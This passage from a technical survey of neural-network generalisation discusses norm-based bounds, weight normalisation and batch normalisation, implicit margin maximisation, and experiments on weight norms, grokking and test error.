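With ten hidden layers and CIFAR-10's 3,072 input values and 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 0.04 times $c_o$. This requires $c = 1$, because a larger $c$ multiplies the bound by $c^k$. With $c = 2$, the bound would be about 41 times $c_o$.

Fixing the norm of the hidden layers may require a much larger norm in the output layer. When the absolute weights add up to 1, no hidden activation can be larger than 1, and no score can be larger than $c_o$. Xu and Wang prove that these networks can still approximate any Lipschitz function if $c_o$ and the number of units are large enough. However, halving the guaranteed error means multiplying $c_o$ by roughly $2^{(m+1)/2}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. That is about 2.8 for two inputs and about 10⁴⁶² for the 3,072 inputs of CIFAR-10. These factors are for the hardest functions. Recognising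 photographs may be much easier, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

Normalising each layer has a clearer advantage in networks with biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. Xu and Wang take the one-hidden-layer network 1 − ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−1 − x). Dividing every weight and bias of the first layer by 100 and multiplying those of the second by 100 keeps the product of the norms the same. The two ReLU terms don't change, but the constant 1 becomes 100, so every output rises by 99. A class of networks with a limit only on the product therefore contains constant functions of any size, and its complexity is infinite. Limiting each layer's norm separately prevents this.

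### Why the Lipschitz constant stops growing with depth

Cisneros-Velarde, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimization and Generalization Guarantees for Weight Normalization*, kept the Euclidean length but replaced the learned scale with a fixed one. In a layer of m units, unit i computes

$$\phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,u_i\cdot a\right), \qquad u_i = \frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|},$$

where a holds the activations of the layer below and φ is the activation function.

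Suppose a changes by a tiny amount in the direction of a vector z of length 1. Per unit of that change, the output of unit i changes by φ′ (u_i·z)/√m. The slope φ′ is at most 1 in absolute value, and so is u_i·z, because u_i and z both have length 1. Each unit therefore adds at most 1/m to the squared length of the output change per unit of input change, and the m units together add at most 1. The layer's Jacobian therefore has a spectral norm of at most 1, so any number of stacked hidden layers never stretches a small change.

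The last layer is an ordinary weight vector that starts with length 1. If training moves it by at most a distance r, its length is at most 1 + r, which is also an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. This bound does not depend on the depth, the width or the raw weights of the hidden layers.

For the squared error loss and L hidden layers, with probability at least 1 − δ, the generalisation gap is then at most

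$$4(2+r)(1+r)\,\frac{\sqrt{2L\ln 2}+1}{\sqrt n} \;+\; 2\left(1+(1+r)^2\right)\frac{\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt n}.$$

For a fixed r, the gap grows as the square root of L/n. With ten hidden layers, 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.23 for r = 0 and 0.65 for r = 1. Both values are informative because the labels lie between −1 and 1, so a network that always outputs 0 has a loss of at most 1.

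The width is absent because each row of the scaled weight matrix has length 1/√m, so the matrix's Frobenius norm is exactly 1 whatever the width. The product of these norms across the layers is therefore also 1. The expression in L is the depth factor from the bound of Golowich and colleagues, whose proof Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues adapt.

A Frobenius norm of 1 severely restricts a wide layer, because the squares of the layer's stretching factors in different directions can add up to no more than 1. A layer that passes on two directions equally strongly must therefore shrink both by a factor of at least √2, and ten such layers shrink them by a factor of at least 32. If the last layer made up for this with a length of 32, r would be at least 31 and the bound would be about 119. The network can keep its signal strong only if nearly every layer passes on a single direction. Training the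 scale would remove both the restriction and the guarantee, because if every layer's scale rose to twice 1/√m, the limit on the Lipschitz constant would grow by a factor of 2ᴸ.

The theorem also requires a fully connected network, inputs of length 1, and a smooth activation function with a slope of at most 1 and a value of 0 at 0. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues give tanh and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, as examples. But GELU's slope reaches about 1.13, so the limit for ten layers would be about 3.4 times as high. Their experiments use networks with two hidden layers and track only training, so they don't test whether the bound predicts test error.

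### A unit-norm constraint hidden in gradient descent

Researchers have also used weight normalisation to explain networks trained without it. Poggio, Banburski and Liao (2019) argue in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks* that ordinary gradient descent controls the norms without any explicit constraint.

In a ReLU network without biases in its hidden layers, each layer's weights can be written as a length ρ times a direction v with Frobenius norm 1. The network's score is then the product of the lengths times the score of the network built from the directions alone. Only the directions affect the classification, so a margin-based bound suggests minimising the training loss while keeping every direction at norm 1. In the limit of very small steps, weight normalisation with one scale per layer does exactly this.

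Let P be the operation that removes the part of a vector pointing along v. The directions then move according to

$$\text{weight normalisation: } \frac{dv}{dt} = -\rho\,P\,\nabla_W L, \qquad \text{ordinary descent: } \frac{dv}{dt} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\,P\,\nabla_W L.$$

The two right-hand sides differ only by a factor of ρ². This changes how fast the directions turn, but in both cases they stop turning when P∇L is zero. Poggio and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradient descent on exponential-type losses, including the usual classification loss, implicitly respects a unit-norm constraint. They calculate that, for a linear classifier, ordinary descent approaches its final direction very slowly, with an error that falls as 1/log t, while the error falls much faster with weight normalisation.

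The equivalence holds only for the Euclidean norm. With any other p-norm, the constrained and unconstrained equations differ, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't impose the limit on sums of absolute weights behind Xu and Wang's cleanest bound.

The constraint on its own excludes no classifier, because any nonzero weight matrix is a length times a direction of length 1. This includes the matrices of a network that has memorised random labels. As the derivation of the margin bounds showed, a limit on the norms is meaningless without the margin, so the hidden constraint can explain generalisation only if training also finds directions with a large margin. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019), the longer version of the argument, therefore treats maximising the margin of the normalised network as the goal.

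*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studies networks whose output scales with a fixed power of the weights, such as ReLU networks without biases. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the margin divided by the norm keeps increasing. In the limit, the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. These are first-order conditions, like a zero gradient in an unconstrained problem, so a point can satisfy them without being the best solution.

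Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, studied whether these points maximise the margin. In fully connected networks with linear activations, training reaches the largest margin. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they found a training set on which training from a random start has a positive probability of ending at a point that is not even a local optimum. In their example, one hidden unit's weights grow without limit while another's never change, so the second unit's share of the total weight shrinks to zero, although using both units would give a larger margin. In ReLU networks of any depth, training maximises the margin locally in each layer if every hidden unit receives a nonzero input from every training example, but it may not maximise the margin over all layers jointly.

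Morwani and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent for Weight Normalized Smooth Homogeneous Neural Nets*, point out that the KKT result doesn't carry over to weight-normalised networks. They compare the standard method with a variant in which $g = e^s$ and training adjusts $s$. Both versions constrain the direction to length 1, but in the variant each unit learns at a rate proportional to the squared length of its weights, so units that are already large grow faster than the rest.

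They tested the effect on the XOR problem, whose two classes no straight line can separate, with a network of 20 hidden units. The problem requires at least four units, and the network with the exponential scale used only four, while an unnormalised network used all 20. The training dynamics therefore matter as well as the constraint, because two methods with the same stopping points can find different solutions.

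### Which solution weight normalisation finds

Least squares is simple enough that the solution can be worked out exactly. Wu, Dobriban and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization and Convergence for Weight Normalization*, study linear regression with more unknowns than data points, so that infinitely many weight vectors fit the data perfectly. Ordinary gradient descent finds the one with the smallest norm if it starts from zero. From any other start, it keeps whatever part of the starting weights doesn't affect predictions on the training data.

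Weight normalisation changes the undetected part. Let c be the learning rate of the scale g divided by that of the direction. Wu and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, the undetected part of the direction satisfies

$$v_t^{\perp} = v_0^{\perp}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{g_0^2-g_t^2}{2c}\right),$$

where $v_0^{\perp}$ and $g_0$ are the starting values. If g grows during training, the undetected part of the direction shrinks. A small c strengthens the effect.

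Their example has two unknowns and one data point, which requires the first unknown to equal 1. The shortest solution is (1, 0), so the ideal second coordinate is 0. The table shows the second coordinate each method reaches, calculated from the formula above.

| Starting weights | Gradient descent | Weight normalisation, c = 1 | Weight normalisation, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
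| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| (0, 2) | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.74 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that weight normalisation ends closer to the shortest solution than gradient descent when g starts below that solution's length, and may end farther away when g starts above it. The table doesn't quite support this, because gradient descent ends closer from (0, 0.5) with equal learning rates. They compare against the solution (1, 1), which gradient descent reaches from (0, 1) but not from (0, 0.5). Their formula for the final weights also uses the length of the shortest solution in place of the final value of g, which is accurate only if the undetected part has nearly vanished.

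Weight normalisation does help when the scale must grow a lot. If the first unknown had to equal 5 instead of 1, weight normalisation with c = 1 would go from (0, 2) to within about 0.0001 of the shortest solution, whereas gradient descent would still end 2 away. In their simulations, too, weight normalisation came close to the shortest solution from a wider range of starting points.

Fixing the scale at first works even better. Wu and colleagues analyse a method close to weight normalisation that updates the direction and then rescales it to length 1. For data matrices with perpendicular rows of length 1, holding g at half the length of the shortest solution at least halves the undetected part at every step. Training g afterwards leads to the shortest solution. Their proofs cover only linear regression, but they connect the result with reports that fixing the scale of a network's last layer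 and training only its direction improves generalisation.

Training can also get stuck if g reaches zero while the direction is unrelated to the targets. This cannot happen if the starting loss is lower than the loss from always predicting zero.

### Weight normalisation against batch normalisation

In practice, the scale is a free parameter and the networks are deep, so the theory has to be checked against measured test errors. Salimans and Kingma trained the same convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in five ways, without data augmentation. One way, mean-only batch normalisation, subtracts the batch mean from each unit's activations but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

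| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 8.43% |
| Weight normalisation | 8.46% |
| Mean-only batch normalisation, ordinary weights | 8.52% |
| Batch normalisation | 8.05% |
| Mean-only batch normalisation, weight normalisation | 7.31% |

Weight normalisation made training much faster, but its test error differed from that of ordinary weights by only three of the 10,000 test images. The two networks can compute the same functions, so there was no reason to expect weight normalisation to reduce capacity.

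In a larger comparison, weight normalisation generalised worse than batch normalisation. Gitman and Ginsburg (2017), in *Comparison of Batch Normalization and Weight Normalization Algorithms for the Large-scale Image Classification*, trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with both methods. The weight-normalised network was more accurate on the training images, but its test accuracy was about six percentage points lower. Stronger weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not close the gap. Training was also less stable with weight normalisation.

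Both comparisons are old, but there is little sign the ranking has changed. Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues, who give weight normalisation its cleanest guarantee, note that it has often had worse test performance than other normalisation methods. Researchers have responded with variants such as weight standardisation.

These results are consistent with the bounds, which apply to networks with fixed scales and only limit how large the generalisation gap can be. A network without a good bound can still have a small gap. But the results count against the idea that normalisation helps because it controls the weights. On ImageNet, the method that normalises the weights directly fitted the training data better but did worse on test data, so the whole deficit came from its larger generalisation gap.

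Salimans and Kingma suggest that batch normalisation has an advantage because its dependence on the rest of the batch adds noise during training. Noise alone didn't help in their experiment, where subtracting the batch mean with ordinary weights gave a test error of 8.52%. They concluded that the best result requires both the noise and the separation of the weights' length from their direction.

Noise is also unlikely to account for most of the six points on ImageNet. Group normalisation has no batch noise either, yet in Wu and He's experiments its error on ResNet-50 was only half a point higher than batch normalisation's. But group normalisation always divides activations by their measured spread, which weight normalisation does only on its first batch. The comparison is indirect because the training recipes differed, but it suggests that rescaling the activations matters more than fixing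 the length of the weights.

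## Experiments in which smaller norms go with lower test error

A bound can be far too large to predict a network's test error and still rank networks in the right order. Researchers have therefore asked whether, among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with smaller norms have lower test error. In several experiments they do, although the experiments used different norms and many of the networks had no normalisation layers.

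### Norms under true and random labels

Neyshabur and colleagues tested four measures in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*: the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, the product of their spectral norms, and the two versions of the path norm. They trained VGG, a convolutional network, on between 10,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, once with true labels and once with random ones. Every network reached zero training error. They divided each measure by the margin, which they set at the 5th percentile of the training examples' margins.

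A good capacity measure should be lower for true labels than for random ones, and it should grow more slowly as the training set grows. A network that memorises random labels needs extra capacity for every image, so the measure should grow roughly in proportion to the number of images, while a network that has found the real pattern should need little extra. All four measures were lower with true labels, and the difference widened as the training set grew. The Frobenius product and the squared version of the path norm showed the difference in growth most clearly.

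A second experiment covered a range of test errors instead of two extremes. It compared VGG networks trained on 10,000 correctly labelled images plus up to 5,000 randomly labelled ones. All the networks classified the 10,000 images perfectly, but their test error and norm measures both rose with the number of random labels.

These results support treating large norms as a sign of memorisation, but they don't show that large norms cause the test errors, because the random labels could produce both. The measures use the raw weight matrices of a plain ReLU network, so their values would be arbitrary in a batch-normalised one. The paper doesn't discuss normalisation layers.

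### Dividing the loss by the norms

In *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018) trained a five-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10. To get versions that matched on the training data but differed on test data, they first trained for 30 epochs with some of the labels swapped at random, then for 80 epochs on the correct labels. From each run they kept the snapshot with a training loss closest to 0.006. All of these networks had zero training error, but those trained on more swapped labels did worse on test images. In another series they left the labels alone and varied the size of the random starting weights, and larger starting weights gave worse test results.

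After training, the experimenters folded the batch normalisation into the weights and biases, so the norms they measured are effective norms. Networks with a larger product of layer norms had a higher test loss. The experimenters then divided each layer's weights by the layer's Frobenius norm, which changes the loss but leaves every classification unchanged. Training loss did not predict test loss before this division, but afterwards the relationship between them was almost linear. For a three-layer network without batch normalisation, the fitted line had a slope of 0.836 and an intercept of 0.377, and it accounted for 99.98% of the variation.

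It helps to work out what the normalised loss measures. Dividing by the norms makes the ten class scores tiny, and ten equal scores give a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.303. For small scores, the loss is approximately

$$\text{normalised loss} \approx \ln 10 - \frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(s_n-\bar s_n\right),$$

where ρ is the product of the layer norms, N is the number of examples, $s_n$ is the raw score of the correct class for example n, and $\bar s_n$ is the average of the ten raw scores. The last term is close to an average margin divided by the product of norms, the ratio that margin bounds depend on. Networks with the same raw training loss have similar raw margins, so most of the difference between them comes from ρ.

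The fitted line passes almost exactly through the point where both losses equal ln 10. In other words, the correct class's average lead on test images was about 84% of its lead on training images, across networks with quite different test errors.

Liao and colleagues also conclude that classical bounds are tight, because the normalised training and test losses are so close. This is much less convincing than their ranking of the networks, which is the useful result. Their fit implies that the normalised test losses differed from one another by only about 0.003. On this scale, even a network trained on random labels has nearly equal training and test loss, although it gets every training label right and does no better than chance on test images, a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points.

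The series with larger starting weights also has a second possible explanation. Larger starting weights lower the effective learning rate of batch-normalised layers, and the slower learning, rather than the larger norm itself, could have harmed the test results.

### Penalising activations

Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm*, removed batch normalisation and tried to replace its effects one at a time. Without normalisation, the activations of a residual network grow exponentially with depth at the start of training. They prevented this with Fixup, a way of choosing the starting weights that sets each residual branch's output to zero. Then they added one of three penalties to the loss:

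- The embedding penalty is the average squared length of the activations that enter the last layer, divided by their number.
- The output penalty is the same quantity for the class scores.
- The standardising penalty pushes every intermediate layer towards a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

None of them is a penalty on weights. All three act on activations, measured on the training data.

| Network | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Wide residual network on CIFAR-10 |
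|---|---|---|
| Fixup, no batch normalisation | 73.1% | 94.9% |
| Fixup and standardising penalty | 74.7% | 95.0% |
| Fixup and output penalty | 76.0% | 95.5% |
| Fixup and embedding penalty | 76.0% | 95.5% |
| Batch normalisation | 75.7% | 96.1% |

On ImageNet, the embedding and output penalties raised accuracy by 2.9 points over Fixup alone and slightly passed batch normalisation. They recovered half of the difference between Fixup and batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, and 1.0 of 1.4 points on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. These are accuracies on held-out images, so the gains could come from a smaller generalisation gap, a better fit to the training data, or both.

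Batch normalisation controls the same activations through its learned scale γ and shift β. Its normalised activations have mean 0 and variance 1, so after scaling and shifting, their average squared length is |γ|² + |β|². Weight decay on γ and β therefore limits the size of the last layer's inputs. Without batch normalisation, weight decay doesn't limit the activations as directly. Dauphin and Cubuk found that the embedding norm grew much larger in those networks, even with carefully tuned weight decay.

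When the embedding norm (the length of the last hidden activations) matched that of the batch-normalised network, the penalties gave similar accuracy. When only the size of the scores matched, the output penalty did much worse. The embedding norm was therefore a better guide to test accuracy than the size of the scores.

Adding a single batch normalisation layer just before the final pooling raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with Fixup to 74.9%, closing about 70% of the gap between Fixup alone and full batch normalisation. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from keeping the final representation small, though given the CIFAR-10 result, something else may also contribute.

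### Test error plotted against the norm

In simple models, researchers can calculate the relation between norm and test error instead of estimating it by sampling. One such model is the random-feature model, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so training adjusts only the p output weights. The model first becomes able to fit every training example when p reaches the number of examples n, which is called the interpolation threshold.

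As p grows, the test error often falls, rises to a peak at the threshold and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), which introduced the curve, linked the second descent to the norm. At the threshold, the only exact fit may need very large weights. With more features there are many exact fits, and training can find the one with the smallest norm. In one example, the scaled norm of the output weights was about 695 with 40 random features and about 159 with 4,000.

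*Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives formulas for the norm and the test error and plots one against the other. The resulting φ curve has two branches and shows no double descent. Below the threshold, the test error first falls and then rises as the norm grows, as in the textbook trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. Above it, adding features reduces both the norm and the test error, and this branch is nearly a straight line if the regularisation is weak.

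This is good evidence that the norm matters in large models, but the norm alone doesn't determine the test error. When models on the two branches have the same norm, the one with more features has the lower error. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the weight norm is the best capacity measure. Their models have one trained layer and no normalisation, so the norm of the output weights directly sets the scale of the function.

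### Generalisation that arrives late

In the experiments so far, researchers measured the norm at the end of training, but grokking lets them watch it change. In grokking, a network fits its training set quickly but generalises only much later. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 for small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. The usual task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime such as 97. A network can memorise the training portion of the 9,409 possible sums for 97 within a few hundred epochs, then stay near chance on the rest for thousands more before its test accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

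Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explained the delay by the overall Euclidean length of the weights. They held this length at different values and minimised the training loss at each. The training loss was high for very short weights and close to zero beyond a certain length. The test loss was lowest in a middle zone and rose on both sides. A network that starts with long weights therefore finds a memorising solution nearby. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the weights exponentially, and the network generalises when the length reaches the middle zone. If it starts at $w_0$ and the zone lies at $w_c$, this takes a time of about

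$$t \approx \frac{\ln(w_0/w_c)}{\lambda}.$$

Halving the weight decay should double the delay between fitting the training set and improving on the test set, and small test networks followed this rule. The researchers also used this account to produce grokking on purpose. When they trained a three-layer ReLU network on only 1,000 MNIST images and enlarged its starting weights, test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted the training set. Keeping the weight norm small nearly removed the delay on modular addition.

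Later work has often found the same pattern. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five networks of the same width generalised at a similar root-mean-square weight of 0.0219 ± 0.0032. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a clear delay between the two. The speed at which the norm shrank predicted the length of the delay, but the norm at memorisation did not.

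*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varies weight decay and shows both the association between smaller norms and lower test error and the limits of that association. Each row covers ten runs on addition modulo 97.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Squared norm at memorisation | Squared norm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
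| 1 | 10 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 232 |

The runs that generalised reliably had shrunk their squared norm by a factor of about seven or ten. But the runs with the smallest norm in the table never generalised, so a small norm doesn't guarantee generalisation.

A falling norm isn't necessary either. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites work by Kumar and colleagues, who trained without weight decay and saw the norm rise while the network began to generalise. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, replaced ordinary weight decay with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights. Their networks still generalised late on addition modulo 97, and the Euclidean norm grew. They prove that, for a broad family of penalties, the delay scales inversely with the product of learning rate and penalty strength. On this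 account, the network needs a slow pressure towards some simple solution, and a small Euclidean norm is only one kind of simplicity. In the theoretical model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalisation can occur even without weight decay.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, also observed rising norms, but their evidence is weaker because they trained networks to imitate one that had already generalised on a related task. The training signal therefore contained much of the solution.

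### Holding the norm in place

The weight decay sweeps can't isolate the effect of the norm because weight decay also changes other things. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) controlled the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained a small network without normalisation layers on addition modulo 59. Without intervention, it generalised at a weight norm of about 54.6. In the intervention runs, they waited until the network had memorised its training set, then rescaled all the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

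| Length held at | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at whatever norm they had, so they did not need to reach a critical norm. But over most of the range, the delay before they generalised grew exponentially with the norm, and a 10% larger norm roughly doubled it. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

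In the bottom row, increasing the length from 46.4 to 71.0 divides the effective learning rate of an Adam-type optimiser by about 1.5. If the norm only slowed down the steps, as in the rival explanation, an eightfold increase in the learning rate would have more than made up for this. It didn't, so in this network the norm has some other effect too. The fast runs at small norms are less informative, since ordinary training with stronger weight decay gave the same combinations of norm and delay.

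Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the effective learning rate in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They trained a one-block transformer without layer normalisation and periodically rescaled its weights to their starting length. It generalised quickly and consistently, whereas networks with a free norm needed strong weight decay to do so. The norm therefore didn't have to fall, as long as the steps were large enough relative to the weights. Truong and colleagues agree on this, but the two studies disagree on how much of the delay in generalisation remains after accounting for the learning rate. Truong and colleagues' evidence on that point is stronger because they clamped the norm over a larger range.

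In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) added a second loss that encourages a transformer to give similar representations to sums with the same answer. This raised the weight norm from about 50 to between 105 and 150, yet 22 of 30 runs generalised. He then trained 15 ordinary networks while forcing their norms to follow the same paths, and none generalised within 50,000 epochs. But holding the norm low made ordinary training generalise a median of 8.6 times faster.

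The 15 failures may only be very long delays, since Truong and colleagues found that delays increase steeply with the norm. The successes at the same norms are more informative. In ordinary training at a large norm, the class scores grew to around 10,000, and the network became so confident on its training examples that little gradient remained. The second loss kept its confidence moderate. The weight norm therefore seems to matter because it affects the size of the scores, not because it measures complexity. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reaches a similar view from a control with matched norms, in which a change in the network's representations, not in its norm, predicted generalisation.

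### Grokking with normalisation layers

Howe left out layer normalisation because it would have made his norm control meaningless. When Truong and colleagues included it in a one-layer transformer, the total norm at which the model generalised varied with the amount of training data. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which turns the final normalised activations into scores, stayed nearly constant. Holding that matrix above its usual norm delayed generalisation by at most a factor of two, and holding the weights of an earlier layer had a comparable effect. When they removed the layer normalisation, the exponential law returned with an exponent about twice as large as before.

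Lyle and colleagues saw an even sharper change when they added layer normalisation to their fixed-norm transformer, which then didn't generalise at all. The normalised inputs to the attention layer, which decides how much each position in the sequence draws on the others, were too large, and attention concentrated on a few positions. The network recovered when they applied weight decay to the learned scales of the normalisation layers.

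The position of the layer also affects generalisation. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found that a one-layer transformer generalised fastest with layer normalisation on the inputs to its feed-forward part, the two-layer network that follows attention. With normalisation only on the inputs that determine where attention goes, it didn't generalise within 10,000 epochs. They also took a network trained without normalisation and measured how its training loss changed when they removed the length of the feed-forward inputs, without altering the training itself. The loss rose sharply while the network was memorising, but the effect weakened as it began to generalise. The memorising solution had relied on the length of these activations, which normalising the feed-forward inputs removes from the start.

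Weight decay can't directly simplify a scale-invariant layer, so *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (Li, 2026) replaces it with a penalty that subtracts about the same amount from each singular value of the weight matrix. The small singular values vanish, leaving a matrix that acts along only a few directions. When trained on 40% of the sums modulo 97, a transformer with RMSNorm passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps under this penalty but stayed below 50% with weight decay. The result is preliminary, and Li reports no averages over repeated runs. Stronger weight decay with more data also worked, possibly by changing the effective learning rate.

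### Correlation and intervention

To test whether the norm causes changes in test error, an experiment has to set the norm and leave the rest of training unchanged. Neyshabur and colleagues and Liao and colleagues changed the labels or the starting weights and then measured the norm, so their results are correlations. The φ curve is also a correlation, because the number of features affects both the norm and the test error. The experiments that held the norm fixed are interventions, but they mostly show that the norm affects how soon a network generalises. With enough steps, every run in Truong and colleagues' table could reach the same high test accuracy.

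In a normalised network, an experiment that changes the raw norm of a scale-invariant layer mostly tests the effect of changing the effective learning rate. To test the norm-based explanation, an experiment has to change a quantity that affects the function the network computes, such as the effective norm or the length of the activations.

Dauphin and Cubuk added their penalties to EfficientNet-B8, a large image network that already had batch normalisation. The embedding penalty raised its ImageNet accuracy from 84.3% to 85.2%, while dropout on the last layer gave 85.1%. The penalty therefore improved test accuracy even in a normalised network, but it both shortens the activations and makes the network less confident in its answers, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

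## Experiments in which norms and test error part ways

In the previous section's experiments, researchers mostly changed one thing, such as the share of wrong labels or the size of the initial weights, and compared the norms. The link between small norms and low test error is much weaker when they vary the amount of data, the architecture or the optimiser. In some of these comparisons, the networks with larger norms have the smaller generalisation gap.

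### More data, larger norms

Every norm-based bound in the second section divides by some power of the number of training examples n, usually √n. Such a bound falls as n grows only if the norms in its numerator grow more slowly than that denominator. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether the norms grow that slowly.

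They trained five-layer fully connected ReLU networks with 1,024 units per layer on MNIST. They used stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of one, and stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Every network therefore reached the same margin, whatever the size of its training set, so dividing the norms by that margin can't change how they compare.

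The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. But the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The 2017 bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues combine these two quantities if the starting weights serve as the reference matrices, and both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error to 37% of its former value and make the bounds almost five times as large.

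The growth rates of the individual terms roughly account for the growth of the bounds. The product of spectral norms grows as n, and dividing by √n leaves n^0.5. If the growth were spread evenly over five layers, each spectral norm would grow as n^0.2. The bounds also include each layer's distance from its initialisation divided by its spectral norm, which would then grow as n^0.4/n^0.2 = n^0.2. Multiplying the two factors gives n^0.7.

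Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the experiment in other settings. The table shows what their exponents imply for a tenfold increase in training data.

| Setting | Test error multiplied by | Bounds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | 0.37 | 4.8 |
| The same networks, with the median margin in the bounds | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | 0.45 | 0.86 |

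Of the choices in the table, the median margin favours the bounds most, because it puts a larger number in the denominator. But it also makes the bound useless, since half the training images fall below the median margin and the training term alone is already 50%. In the last two rows the bounds at least fall, though much more slowly than the test error. The growth with batch size 1 was even faster with 128 units per layer (n^0.94) and with 2,000 (n^0.79).

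The stopping rule might also explain the growth in the norms, since the usual classification loss can push the weights towards infinity. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore switched to the squared error, which has a minimum at a finite distance. The distance from initialisation still grew as n^0.35 and the product of spectral norms as n^0.315, while the test loss fell as n^−0.38.

Much of the growth seems to come from randomness in the training steps. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained twice on the same images in a different order, the distance between the two sets of weights grew with the number of images as fast as the distance from the start. Larger batches make the steps less random, which would explain the better result with batches of 32 images. With the training set fixed at 16,384 images, smaller batches lowered the test error slightly but raised the bounds by a factor of about 100. The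 distances also seem to have little effect on the predictions. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks on different samples from the same starting weights, every network on the straight line between them had the same test error.

A smaller version of the experiment, on the blog of Kolter's research group, Locus Lab, uses simple, correctly labelled data. The two classes are points on two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.2. As the training set grew from 256 to 16,384 points, the test error of a network with 1,000 hidden units fell, while three norm-based bounds rose.

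Neyshabur and colleagues found that norms grew more slowly with the number of training examples, n, when the labels were true than when they were random, and they counted this in the norms' favour. This is a fair test of whether norms distinguish learning from memorising, but a generalisation bound shrinks with more data only if its numerator grows more slowly than √n. In Nagarajan and Kolter's main experiment, the numerator grew at least as fast as n^1.18.

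None of these networks used normalisation layers or weight decay. Nagarajan and Kolter say that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation, but they prove that it can't explain generalisation in some settings without such regularisation. The next section covers that proof alongside the repair attempts. The evidence for normalised networks comes from two much larger comparisons.

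### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. Three choices for each gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks, and repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN, brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained each network until its loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss would have predicted the test error. They calculated more than 40 capacity measures for the trained networks.

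All the networks had batch normalisation, because many settings would not reach a low loss without it. Before computing any measure, Jiang and colleagues folded γ, β and the stored averages into the weights of the preceding convolution. The norms they report are therefore effective norms, so the arbitrary scale of the raw weights can't explain the results.

They judged each measure by Kendall's rank correlation τ. Each pair of networks counts +1 if the one with the larger measure also has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it doesn't. τ is the average over all pairs, so 1 means perfect ranking, 0 means no better than chance and −1 means exactly reversed ranking. They also calculated a stricter score, Ψ, by computing τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then averaging over the groups and over the seven settings. The percentages in the table are calculated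 from τ, ignoring ties.

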